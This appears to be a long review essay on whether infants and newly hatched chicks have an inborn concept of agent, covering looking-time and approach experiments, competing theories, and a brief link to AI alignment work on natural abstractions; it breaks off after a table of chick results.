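# Inborn agency detection in infants and animals, and whether "agent" is a natural concept

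## The question and how it is studied

Young infants, newly hatched chicks and several other animals respond to some moving shapes as if the shapes were alive or trying to get somewhere. In one often-repeated experiment, a one-year-old watches a small disc on a screen jump over a block to reach a larger disc, repeatedly, until the infant loses interest. The block is then removed. The infant now looks longer when the small disc makes the same jump over nothing than when it travels straight to the large disc. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues reported the original result in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995) and concluded that infants of that age can treat the disc as a rational agent.

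Adults do something similar but read more into what they see. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes a 1944 study in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. The viewers described the shapes as living characters who fought with one another. But adults have had decades of experience with other people, compared with the infant's one year.

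An agent, in the sense used here, is something that acts towards goals and adjusts its actions to circumstances. The infant's extra looking may show that it has this concept, perhaps without having had to learn it, or it may reflect something much simpler, such as an expectation that moving things take short paths. If infants do have the concept, they might have it because the world contains agents and any learner good at prediction would end up with the idea, or because evolution happened to equip some animals with it.

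### Four separate abilities

People who discuss these experiments often fail to distinguish four things an infant might be doing. The least demanding is noticing that something is alive. Animacy is the property of being, or looking like, a living thing that moves itself. An animacy cue is a simple feature that makes a thing look alive, such as starting to move unaided or changing speed when nothing has touched it. Torabian and Grossman describe human newborns turning towards shapes with such cues within a couple of days of birth. An infant can do this without supposing the shape is going anywhere in particular.

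To attribute a goal, an infant must also treat a movement as directed at an object or outcome, and use that to predict later movements. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the other toy than when it went to the new place for the same one. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, thinks this result is not enough to show goal attribution, since the infants may only have linked the hand with the toy. His test is whether an observer stops expecting the action once it is no longer needed to reach the goal. He calls the way of thinking that passes this test the teleological stance, which explains an action by its goal, the physical constraints and the assumption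 of efficiency, without reference to mental states.

Attributing a mental state goes a step further than attributing a goal, though the difference is easy to miss in ordinary speech. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate it with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome in the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's desire. The two answers nearly always lead to the same prediction, but they can differ when the chicken is wrong about something. If it runs to a spot where there used to be grain, an observer can't explain the run by where the grain really is, but can explain it by the chicken's false belief that the grain is still there. Csibra and Gergely think that infants begin with goals and add desires and beliefs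 later. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*, disagree and argue that infants infer mental states when they watch an agent act in a simple scene.

Researchers also study whether infants and animals judge agents as good or bad. Torabian and Grossman cite experiments in which infants of about six months prefer a shape that has helped another shape to one that has hindered it. De Roni, Geraci and colleagues studied a similar question in chicks in *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* (2023). They note that infants consistently choose an object that approaches others over one that repels them. Baillargeon and colleagues point out that infants must work out which things are agents, and what their goals are, before they can evaluate such scenes.

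Having the concept "agent" requires one of these abilities, goal attribution. Recognizing that something looks alive is not enough. Baillargeon and colleagues use a ceiling fan to illustrate why self-propulsion is poor evidence of agency, since a fan turns by itself but performs one fixed action for as long as it runs. A chick that walks up to a self-starting ball therefore has not shown that it has the concept. An agent also does not have to move about. The same review mentions preliminary evidence that infants treat a motionless object as an agent if it beeps when one particular thing comes into view and stays silent for another. An observer may also attribute beliefs, desires and moral character to an agent, but could have the concept without attributing any of these, so a baby who cannot follow a false belief may still have it.

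### Inborn, prior and natural

An ability is inborn if the individual has it without having learned it from its own experience. An ability present at birth or hatching is not necessarily inborn, because earlier experience may have helped to form it. According to work by Gilbert Gottlieb, reviewed by Versace and Vallortigara (2015) in *Origins of Knowledge*, duck embryos call inside the egg, and hearing themselves is enough to steer the ducklings towards the calls of their own species after hatching. An inborn ability can also take months to mature, so one that first appears at five months might be either learned or inborn.

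A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data, a term from statistics that researchers now also apply to animals. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) hatched chicks in darkness and then gave them a choice between a red circle moving up a screen and one moving down. The median preference for the rising circle was 60.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Few lifeless things rise by themselves, so assuming that a rising thing is alive helps a chick look for its mother. Later data can overturn a prior, and one species can evolve a prior that another lacks.

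A natural concept is one that a wide range of learners would form because of how the world is. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, call it a natural abstraction. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) states the hypothesis that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. If so, many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, would learn roughly the same concepts.

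A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* observed that a human concept can be natural in this sense only if it depends mostly on the thing it refers to, and not on evolutionary or cultural history. The commenter thought "tree" was a better candidate than "justice", because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts that would be different if humans had evolved differently. Wentworth replied, among other things, that not every mind has to use every natural concept. Prehistoric islanders near the equator, for example, would have had no use for "snow". The question here is whether "agent" is more like "tree" or more like "justice".

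Whether a concept is inborn is a separate question from whether it is natural. An inborn concept might be peculiar to animals that need their mothers, or it might be one that any learner would eventually reach, which evolution built in so that young animals need not learn it. We cannot tell which is true just by showing that chicks or babies have the concept without learning it.

Alignment researchers have a practical interest in the question. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the arrangements of particles that make them up, so a machine needs some version of human concepts to respect human wishes. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's account of its plans, describes the hope that if the environment largely determines which concepts a learner forms, engineers might find an AI system's own representation of human values and make that the system's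 target. The group calls this far from a sufficient plan for safety. "Agent" matters particularly here because the people whose wishes are at stake are agents, and an AI system may be one too. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Wentworth discusses a plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with cases that include bacteria and financial markets.

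Others doubt that "agent" is a natural concept. *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people made the concept to understand one another and that it could mislead them when they apply it to AI systems. One reader replied that evolution and reinforcement learning (training by reward) make agency a rather natural concept, especially for an organism that can move around and can sense and handle things.

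### How the looking experiments work

Infants cannot report what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look at events. Infants look less at an event as it is repeated, which is called habituation. In a typical procedure, each trial lasts until the infant has looked away for two seconds, and the experimenter repeats the event until looking time has dropped by a set amount. Some laboratories instead show every infant the same number of trials, and call this familiarisation.

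The test comes next. Violation of expectation is a method that infers an expectation from longer looking at events that break it. Each infant sees two new events, one that fits the supposed expectation and one that breaks it, and half the infants see them in the opposite order. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, separate two quantities in such data:

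violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking on the last habituation trial

An invented example shows how the reasoning goes. Forty nine-month-olds watch the disc jump over a block that stands in its way. Another forty, the control group, watch the same jump with the block standing behind the disc, where it obstructs nothing. The experimenter then removes the block for everyone and shows both groups the same two films. Their average looking times, in seconds, are these:

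| Where the block stood | Last habituation trial | Straight path | Jump over nothing | Jump minus straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | 12.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 |
| Behind the disc | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 0.1 |

In the main group, the novelty effect is 1.5 seconds and the violation effect is 2.5 seconds. If the violation effect varies between infants with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the standard error of the average across 40 infants is 5/√40, or about 0.8 seconds. An average of 2.5 seconds is then about three standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce.

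The control group tests whether infants simply like watching jumps, or look longer at a curved path than a straight one. Control infants saw exactly the same jump and straight path as the main group, and looked about equally long at both. Novelty does not explain the result either, because in the main group the jump was the familiar movement and the straight path the new one. The main group looked at the jump 2.5 seconds longer than at the straight path, and the control group 0.1 seconds longer. The important figure is the 2.4-second difference between the groups, which is noisier than either figure alone. Its standard error is about 1.1 seconds, so it is only just above the usual threshold of two standard errors.

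The control does not rule out every alternative explanation. An infant who had learned the rule "it jumps when something is in the way" might look longer at the needless jump without any thought of a goal. The control also doesn't show whether the expectation is inborn or learned, because nine-month-olds have already seen people walk around furniture.

The invented effects are close in size to real ones. Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and found average effects of 2.1 seconds for violation and 1.7 seconds for novelty. Critics dispute how far to trust differences this small.

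Another measure, anticipatory looking, uses an eye tracker to record where the infant looks before an action is over, so the infant has to predict the outcome. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, showed nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a round screen and came out beside one of two toys. They counted a glance across the screen as a prediction if it came before the fish had been back in view for 200 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a reaction takes. After several trials they swapped the toys. The infants' looking times indicated that they expected the fish to go to the same toy, but their anticipatory gaze did not. If it predicted anything, it was that the fish would go to the same place as before the swap. The two measures agreed only after the third birthday. An infant can therefore seem to attribute a goal by one measure and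 not by the other, so it is risky to treat either as a direct measure of what the infant thinks.

### How the approach experiments work

Human babies are difficult subjects for studying what is inborn. They can do little soon after birth except look, and researchers are not allowed to raise them in darkness to keep them from learning. Chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, and researchers can keep them in the dark until the test. Chicks also have a reason to choose between objects, because they become attached to the first conspicuous one they meet, which in nature is usually the mother hen. Biologists call this process filial imprinting.

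Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, used the standard set-up. On its first day out of the egg, a chick that has never seen anything goes into the middle of a white corridor 85 centimetres long, with a film playing at each end, one the target and the other a comparison. A record of where it spends the next six minutes gives the score:

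preference = time near the target ÷ (time near the target + time near the other film) × 100

A chick that spends 150 seconds by the target, 100 by the other film and the rest in between scores 60. Individual chicks vary a good deal and the average preferences are small, so the experimenters tested 100 chicks in each condition. They had expected chicks to favour a shape that always moved with the same end in front, as animals usually do. In their first experiment, the males showed no preference, and the females spent only 36.6% of the time they were near either film by that shape.

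Such a score shows that the chicks can tell two films apart and like one better, but finding out why takes further tests. Bliss and colleagues, for example, had to check whether their chicks were avoiding the falling circle rather than approaching the rising one. They gave other chicks a choice between the falling circle and a blank screen, and the chicks went to the circle. A chick's walk down the corridor is also evidence only of what attracts it, whereas the looking experiments, which use habituation and violation of expectation, are evidence of what an infant expects to happen next. A preference for self-starting objects is a response to an animacy cue. To find goal attribution with the chick method, an experimenter would need two films that matched in every cue and differed only in whether the movement served a goal.

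### Five views

Five views of these responses are in play, and a person could consistently hold more than one of them.

- Infants have an inborn concept of agent, with which they assign goals to unfamiliar things and expect them to act efficiently.
- Only detectors for simple features of motion are inborn, and a newborn that turns towards a self-starting shape has no idea of a goal.
- Infants learn about goals from experience, by acting themselves and by watching other people act.
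- Because a miss (failing to detect an agent that is there) can cost an animal its life and a false alarm (detecting one where there is none) usually costs little, evolution has tilted agency detection towards false alarms.
- "Agent" is a natural concept, which any good enough predictor of the world would come to form, whether it was an infant, a bird or a machine.

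## The case for an inborn concept of agent

The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke, Susan Carey, Renée Baillargeon, György Gergely and Gergely Csibra all think that infants have an abstract system for reasoning about agents. In their view, infants are ready from the start to see goal-directed behaviour in anything that shows it, rather than first learning what people do and later extending this to other things. Even a box or a coloured disc can therefore count as an agent if it behaves like one.

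Spelke's theory has the widest scope. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) proposes that children start life with at least six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but they represent things that nobody can see directly, such as an actor's intention. Infants use the agent system for a person and a hen alike, treating the actions of both as efficient, aimed at goals, guided by what the agent perceives, and able to cause changes in other things.

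Spelke expects the system to be abstract for evolutionary reasons. If it arose in a distant ancestor of humans, birds and fish, it had to serve descendants with very different bodies and habitats, and knowledge about hands or faces would have been useless to most of them. She thinks the gaps in infants' knowledge fit this account. Three-month-olds, for example, do not yet expect a person to be reaching for an object rather than a place, so they apparently have to learn which goals people usually have. This is a good argument that an ancient system would be abstract, but it doesn't show that infants have such a system. Spelke and the others rely on experiments to show that.

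### How the teleological stance works

Csibra and Gergely propose that infants take a "teleological stance", relating an action to a goal and to the constraints on reaching it. In the film of the jumping disc, the action is the jump, the goal is contact with the larger disc, and the constraint is the block. In their account, the goal explains the action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it under those constraints, which they call the principle of rational action. If the action fails this test, the infant cannot explain it by the goal and has no particular expectation about what will happen next.

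Efficiency links the three elements, so an infant who knows any two can work out the third. Csibra illustrates this with a bottle of wine. If you know that someone wants the wine and that the bottle has a cork, you can predict that they will pull the cork. If you see them pulling it, you can infer that they want the wine. If you see them driving in a corkscrew and know that they want the wine, you can infer that there is a cork, even if you can't see it.

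The film of the jumping disc tests whether infants can predict the disc's action. Gergely and colleagues found that twelve-month-olds apparently could, and a 1999 follow-up found the same at nine months. In the control condition, where the block had stood behind the disc, both age groups looked about equally at the jump and the straight path, so they did not simply expect everything that moves to take the shortest route. Csibra and Gergely's explanation is that the control infants had seen a jump that no goal could justify, so they had no basis for a prediction.

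*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* describes a recent version of the test, in which 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour to its object than when it went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, which means the results were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at the detour as if there is no difference.

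Inferring the goal is harder to test, because the infant must not see the agent reach it. Csibra and his colleagues made a film in which a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball goes round them, and both leave the screen before the chase ends. One group of twelve-month-olds then saw a version with a wider gap, and looked longer when the large ball still went round the barriers than when it followed the small ball through. Another group saw the part of the scene that had been hidden, where the small ball stopped. They looked longer when the large ball went past it than when it stopped beside it. These infants had never seen the chase end, so they could not have been relying on memory.

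The infants had, however, seen the chase many times. In *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, Southgate and Csibra showed it only once and found that thirteen-month-olds could still infer the outcome.

To test whether infants infer the constraint, the experimenters hid part of the ball's path behind a screen. Twelve-month-olds watched the ball jump over the hidden area on its way to another ball. The experimenters then removed the screen to show either a block or an empty space, and the infants looked longer at the empty space. As Csibra notes, no law of physics requires a block to be there. The infants had reason to expect one only if they saw the jump as an efficient way to reach the other ball.

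A rule such as "it jumps when something is in the way" would account for the jumping disc and the hidden block, but not the chase. An infant could explain the chase with another rule, that chasers stop when they reach what they are chasing, and might have learned both rules by watching people. But the list of rules gets longer with each experiment, while the teleological stance explains all the results with one principle. That is a reason to think one-year-olds have something like the principle, though they could still have learned it.

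Spelke and her colleagues have extended the idea of efficiency from how an agent reaches a goal to how much the goal is worth. In an experiment that Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Spelke published in 2017, ten-month-olds watched a character take a more costly action to reach one target than to reach another. Both targets then became equally easy to reach. The infants looked longer when the character went to the target that had cost it less, so they seem to have expected it to choose the one it had worked harder for. The reasoning this requires is simple to write down:

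net benefit = value of the goal − cost of the action

An efficient agent acts only when the goal is worth more to it than the effort required, so an agent that makes a great effort must value the goal highly. The result is hard to explain by an expectation about paths, because the two routes in the test took equal effort and a preference for short or easy movements would not favour either target.

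### Hands, rods and boxes

The characters in these films were shapes, but Woodward's experiments with a human hand seemed to show that infants attribute goals only to people. Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, compared the hand with a rod about the size of the actor's arm. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand switched to the other toy, but not when the rod did. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand switched toys, but did not respond this way to an inanimate object with finger-like parts that closed around the toy.

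Some psychologists concluded that goal attribution begins with familiar human actions. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) calls this the "narrow scope" view and contrasts it with the teleological stance. Another of Woodward's results supports the narrow view. When a woman repeatedly laid the back of her hand against one toy instead of grasping it, nine-month-olds formed no expectation about which toy she would touch next. If the narrow view is right, young infants have no abstract concept of agent, only some knowledge about hands that they will later generalise.

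On the narrow view, infants should attribute goals to people first and to other things only later. Yuyan Luo and Baillargeon tested this in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (2005) with five-month-olds, who were then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people. The infants first saw a box moving back and forth in the middle of a stage. Then the experimenters added two objects, and the box went to one and rested against it. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer when the box went to the other object, just as they do with a hand. So the study did not find the predicted delay between people and boxes.

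Luo and Baillargeon also gave the box a long handle whose end stuck out through the side wall of the stage, and the infants no longer had any expectation about where the box would go. Baillargeon and colleagues explain that the handle made it unclear whether the box controlled its own movements. The same explanation may apply to Woodward's rods, which an infant might well have taken for tools that somebody else was moving.

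In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra used a plain box to test the efficiency principle in younger infants. Earlier work had suggested that infants of about six months expect efficiency only of humans and humanlike things. In one study, 6.5-month-olds treated a humanoid robot as an agent even though it took exactly the same path around an obstacle every time. Csibra showed some infants the box going around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and showed others the box always taking the same side. When the obstacle was gone, infants who had seen the box vary its path looked longer if it still made a detour, but the other infants did not. The box looked the same in both conditions, so its appearance cannot explain the difference. Csibra concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed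 agent.

This differs slightly from the definition of an agent as something that adjusts its actions to circumstances. The obstacle stayed in place, so nothing in the scene required the box to switch between going left and going right across trials. The infants apparently took this variation between two equally good routes as a sign that the box was choosing, without needing to see it respond to a change.

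### How infants recognise a new agent

An infant who is prepared to treat a box as an agent also needs some way to tell which boxes to treat this way. In 1990 the psychologist David Premack proposed that infants see intention in anything that moves by itself. Several later theories adopted the idea, and Gergely and colleagues started with it as one of their hypotheses.

Baillargeon and colleagues now prefer a different criterion, which they call internal control. Infants treat a new thing as an agent if there is enough evidence that it chooses when and how to act. Such evidence includes taking different routes around an obstacle and turning towards one of two objects before approaching it. It also includes responding purposefully to a change, as Luo and Baillargeon's box did when it stopped going back and forth once there were objects to go to. Infants also learn which visible features usually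 go with agency, such as faces and fur. This would explain why the humanoid robot passed the test without varying its path.

The response can also be to another agent. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* recounts a well-known early experiment in which two-month-olds could make a toy above the crib move by moving their heads. These infants moved their heads more and cooed and smiled at the toy, while infants whose toy moved regardless of their behaviour did neither. Psychologists call a reaction contingent if it depends on somebody else's behaviour. Smiling at a contingent toy shows that infants enjoy it or find it sociable, but not that they think it has a goal.

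Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, used a more demanding test with 83 twelve-month-olds. Infants of this age often look where another person turns to look. Johnson and her colleagues wanted to know whether they would do the same for a brown, furry, dog-sized object with no distinct body parts. The object had a face for some infants and none for others. For some, it also beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed its lights when the infant moved. For the rest, it beeped and flashed just as often, but on a schedule copied from another infant's session. After a minute, the object turned 45 degrees towards one of two targets. The score is the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the opposite direction, averaged over trials:

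| What the infant faced | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A person who responded to the infant | 1.62 |
| Object with a face that responded | 1.54 |
| Object without a face that responded | 1.35 |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 |
| Object without a face that did not respond | −0.46 |

The first four scores are reliably above zero, and the last is not reliably different from zero. A face or a contingent reaction was therefore enough to make infants follow the object, and having both made little difference. The object with neither still beeped, flashed and turned by itself, so self-generated activity alone was not enough.

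Johnson and colleagues say that their results do not settle what infants think when they follow a turn. Csibra suspects that they think very little. He suggests that infants take a contingent reaction as a sign that something is communicating, and then simply follow the direction of movement. A later experiment by Johnson's group makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because it tested whether contingency affects goal attribution. Twelve-month-olds watched a green, fuzzy oval approach one of two objects and rest against it, and the objects were then swapped. If the oval had first had a "conversation" with an experimenter, beeping in reply to her speech, the infants expected it to go to the same object again. They formed no expectation without this exchange, or when the oval had beeped while she stayed silent or stayed silent while she talked.

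In these conversations the infant only watched. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether any contingent exchange between a person and an object would lead infants to treat the object as an agent. They tested 12- and 13-month-olds, 25 in each condition, with another furry object that answered an experimenter with beeps. The experimenter either talked to it, clapped his hands at it playfully, or knocked two sticks together with a neutral expression. The timing of the object's replies was the same in all three conditions. Infants followed the object's turn after the conversation and after the hand clapping, but not after the sticks, even when the experimenter stared at the object while he knocked them together. The hand-clapping result is the weakest, because infants followed the turn at above-chance rates on the main measure, looking time, but not on two other common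 ways of scoring the same recordings.

Beier and Carey conclude that infants need to recognise the exchange as a social one. Baillargeon and colleagues think that an object has an apparent goal when it takes part in a conversation or game, but not when it beeps at a pair of sticks. In either case, the infant needs to know what a conversation or a clapping game is, and one-year-olds have taken part in plenty of both. This way of spotting agents therefore probably depends on experience, even if the concept of agent itself does not.

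### Whether an agent must move itself

Infants did not treat the silent green oval, the faceless furry object or the box with the fixed path as agents, though all three moved by themselves. These results count against Premack's proposal, which implies that self-propulsion is enough for agency. Self-propulsion might still be necessary.

*Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* reports a recent experiment in which 48 twelve-month-olds watched a circle move towards a toy. For some infants the circle set off by itself, and for others a rod launched it. The motion was otherwise identical, and it looked goal-directed because the circle moved persistently and efficiently and repeatedly ended up at the same toy. The experimenters then moved the toy and introduced a new one. Looking time went up again in both conditions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that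 both groups had attributed a goal to the circle.

If self-propulsion were necessary for attributing a goal, infants who saw the rod launch the circle should not have attributed one to the circle. Their longer looking therefore counts against the requirement, if it reflects goal attribution and not just interest in a rearranged scene. But such interest could also explain why both groups reacted in the same way.

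Older experiments support the same conclusion. Csibra reports that nine- and twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a shape even after he and his colleagues had removed every sign that it was alive or moved itself, as long as the infants could see that its approach was efficient. In another study, twelve-month-olds were less ready to attribute goals to objects that something else had launched, but still tended to do so if the objects moved efficiently. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* lists several more such findings and notes that they have had little attention because most come from control conditions. Together, these findings suggest that self-propulsion makes goal attribution more likely but is not necessary for it.

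Infants may care less about where an object's energy comes from than about what steers it. This would reconcile the finding with the handle experiment, in which an outside influence on the box was enough to stop infants attributing a goal to it. Someone holding a handle can steer the box all the way to the object, whereas a rod that launches a circle has no further control over where it goes.

Infants do use self-propulsion, but for other purposes. Five-month-olds are not surprised when a box they have seen move by itself stays put after something hits it or reverses direction, but they are surprised when an inert box does these things. In a study that Baillargeon and colleagues describe, eight-month-olds looked longer when a new object turned out to be hollow, but only if the object had both moved by itself and behaved like an agent. They apparently expected an animal to have insides, but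 not an object with only one of these properties.

### Whether infants attribute mental states

Researchers who think infants have an abstract concept of agent disagree about what it includes. Gergely and colleagues first described their twelve-month-olds as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. Csibra and Gergely later dropped the beliefs and desires but kept the assumption of rational action. The jumping disc experiment fits both descriptions, because an infant who thinks "there is a block" will expect the same jump as one who thinks "the disc believes there is a block", although the first infant has less to keep track of.

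According to Csibra and Gergely, children add mental states when they need to explain the actions of people who are mistaken or pretending. They compare this to how mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every number would have a square root. Allowing for false beliefs lets the child keep treating an action as rational even when it makes no sense given the facts.

They also described a way to test whether attributing goals is just a shorthand for attributing mental states. If it were, people who have difficulty attributing mental states should have difficulty attributing goals too. Many people with autism do poorly on tests of mental-state attribution, but Csibra and Gergely predicted in 1998 that these people would still understand goal-directed action. In 2003 Csibra cited two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes much as other people do. This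 is evidence that people can have difficulty attributing mental states without having difficulty attributing goals, though it doesn't show which ability comes first in infancy.

Baillargeon and colleagues think infants attribute mental states from the beginning, but some of their evidence is from children too old to settle the question. For example, 16-month-olds expect a woman to reach for a toy under a transparent cover rather than an identical one under an opaque cover, although both are equally easy to reach. Csibra and Gergely can accept this result, since Csibra expects an understanding of minds to develop during the second year.

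An experiment by Luo with eight-month-olds is harder for them to explain. A woman gazed at one of two toys without reaching for it. Infants of about this age did not conclude that she preferred that toy when her hands were free, but they did when she was holding a cup by both handles. If they had simply linked her face with the toy, her hands should have made no difference. They seem instead to have taken the cup as the reason she didn't reach for a toy she liked. Csibra wrote in 2003 that there was no evidence of infants aged one or younger working out goals from where a person looks, and Luo's result looks like such evidence. It suggests that infants connect seeing with wanting before their first birthday, though it does not show that they understand false beliefs.

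The two camps also disagree about preferences. Baillargeon and colleagues say that when an infant sees an agent repeatedly reach for the only object present, the infant can't tell whether the agent likes it, and so has no expectation once a second object appears. Mikołaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate tested nine-month-olds in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*. They found that infants do expect the agent to stay with the first object, as long as its earlier action was an efficient way of reaching it. Hernik and Southgate point out that goals would otherwise be of little use for prediction. An infant who saw one person chase another into a crowd couldn't predict whom the chaser would follow without knowing how the chaser felt about everyone else there. Baillargeon and colleagues accept the finding but argue that an agent that makes an effort to reach something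 must like it. The two camps still disagree on whether infants' expectation comes from the agent's liking for the object or from the link between the action and its outcome.

Spelke takes a position in between. She includes perception and valued goals in the infant's knowledge of agents, but assigns shared attention and emotion to a separate system for social beings. She thinks infants begin to combine the two systems towards the end of the first year, and that children learn fuller concepts of mental states.

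### Why success at six months might not mean inborn

Most of these infants were between five and thirteen months old, so they could already have learned about goals by watching people. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that Spelke assumes core knowledge is innate and does not explain how it develops.

One reply is that infants attribute goals to things they have had no chance to learn about, such as a box that chooses between two objects. In *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, Southgate, Johnson and Csibra showed infants human movements that are physically impossible. The infants had never made or seen such movements, but still treated them as goal-directed. Csibra cautiously concludes from the box study, which tested 6.5-month-olds, that infants' bias towards explaining actions by goals is "not entirely derived"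 from experience.

Even this may be too strong. These results count against learning tied to the look of a hand or to movements infants can make themselves, but they do not rule out more general learning. An infant might notice, from watching its parents, that some things keep reaching the same place by short and varying routes. It could then recognise the same pattern in the movements of a box, just as a child who has learned to count apples can count buttons.

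Another reply is to test younger infants. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) and Liu (2019) report that three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, already make sense of other people's reaching. Infants this young have had less time to learn and cannot have learned from reaching themselves, but they could still have watched a great many reaches. Newborns and dark-reared chicks have had almost no chance to learn by watching, but experiments with them have mostly tested responses to animacy cues rather than to goals.

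Spelke also argues from depth perception, which is better understood. In the "visual cliff" experiments, an animal stands on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other, both covered by glass. Rats reared in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats reared in darkness at first walked onto both sides, then began to avoid the deep one over the next few days as their vision improved. They could not have learned this from experience, because the glass had held them up every time. Failure in very young infants therefore doesn't settle whether an ability is inborn, and neither does success in older ones.

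Research on depth also partly answers Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint about development. Before a mouse has seen anything, its retina produces waves of activity that resemble the patterns the mouse will later see as it moves forward, and Spelke suggests that these waves may help set up depth perception. Something similar could in principle prepare an infant to recognise goals. But the retinal waves only have to simulate the way a scene flows past a moving eye, and it is much less clear what activity in an unborn brain could simulate an agent taking the shortest path to its goal.

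## The case that only simple motion detectors are inborn

A circuit that registers a sudden change of speed would be much easier to build before birth than one that recognises the shortest path to a goal. Some psychologists and biologists think evolution produced only the simpler kind. On their view, newborns turn towards things that start moving by themselves or speed up for no visible reason, which is useful because such things are usually alive. By watching them, the young animal learns what living things are like and, perhaps much later, that they have goals.

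This view developed from Premack's proposal that infants see intention in whatever moves by itself, but it attributes less understanding to newborns. In the psychologist Alan Leslie's theory, as Mascalzoni describes it in *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, infants detect self-propelled motion at an early stage of processing and treat the object as having an internal source of energy. They need further evidence, above all goal-directed behaviour, to treat it as having intentions.

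Szilvia Biro and Leslie later turned this into a theory of development called "cue-based bootstrapping". In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) summarise it as the view that infants are born sensitive to low-level motion cues, start learning from these, and acquire the concept of animacy later. *I like the way you move*, a review of research on infants, contrasts this theory with core knowledge. Spelke proposes that infants have a system dedicated to agents, whereas Biro and Leslie propose that they begin with general sensitivities that happen to pick out agents.

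Most of the evidence comes from the biologist Giorgio Vallortigara and his collaborators, who work mainly with chicks. In *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022) describe the inborn biases as building blocks for later social knowledge.

### What dark-hatched chicks can show

Di Giorgio and colleagues tested newborns who were 12 to 139 hours old, with an average age of 43 hours. Even the youngest had had half a day to see people move. A chick taken straight from a dark incubator has seen nothing, so it cannot have learned its preferences by watching.

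Chicks kept in the dark can still have other kinds of experience, however. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, put each chick on a slow treadmill in the dark for half an hour before the test, because earlier work had shown that such exercise is crucial for these preferences to develop. Miura and Matsushima (2016), in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*, found that visual experience can have a similar effect. Their chicks came to prefer animal-like motion after watching almost any moving pattern of dots, even a random one, but not after watching a still one. Since randomly moving dots carry no information about how animals move, the experience seems to trigger the preference without supplying its content, which is compatible with calling the preference inborn.

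### Self-starting, speeding up and rising

The evidence on self-propulsion comes from an experiment with newly hatched chicks. *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) reports it, and Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis describes it in detail. The chicks spent about 90 minutes in front of a film of two ovals, one red and one purple. Oval A moved until it touched oval B. A then stopped and B moved off. Adults who watch this see A as moving by itself and B as pushed. After the film, each chick had six minutes in a corridor with one oval at each end.

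Other chicks watched altered versions of the film. If the order of movement is reversed, or B waits three seconds before leaving, adults see both ovals as moving by themselves. In another version, screens covered the beginning and end of the sequence, so A still pushed B but the chicks could not see how A had started moving.

| What the chicks had watched | Number of chicks | Time near the oval that had moved first |
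|---|---|---|
| A hits B, and B moves off at once | 102 | 60.7% |
| B moves first, then A | 137 | 45.0% |
| A touches B, and B moves off after 3 seconds | 123 | 51.0% |
| A hits B, but screens hide A's start | 75 | 45.8% |

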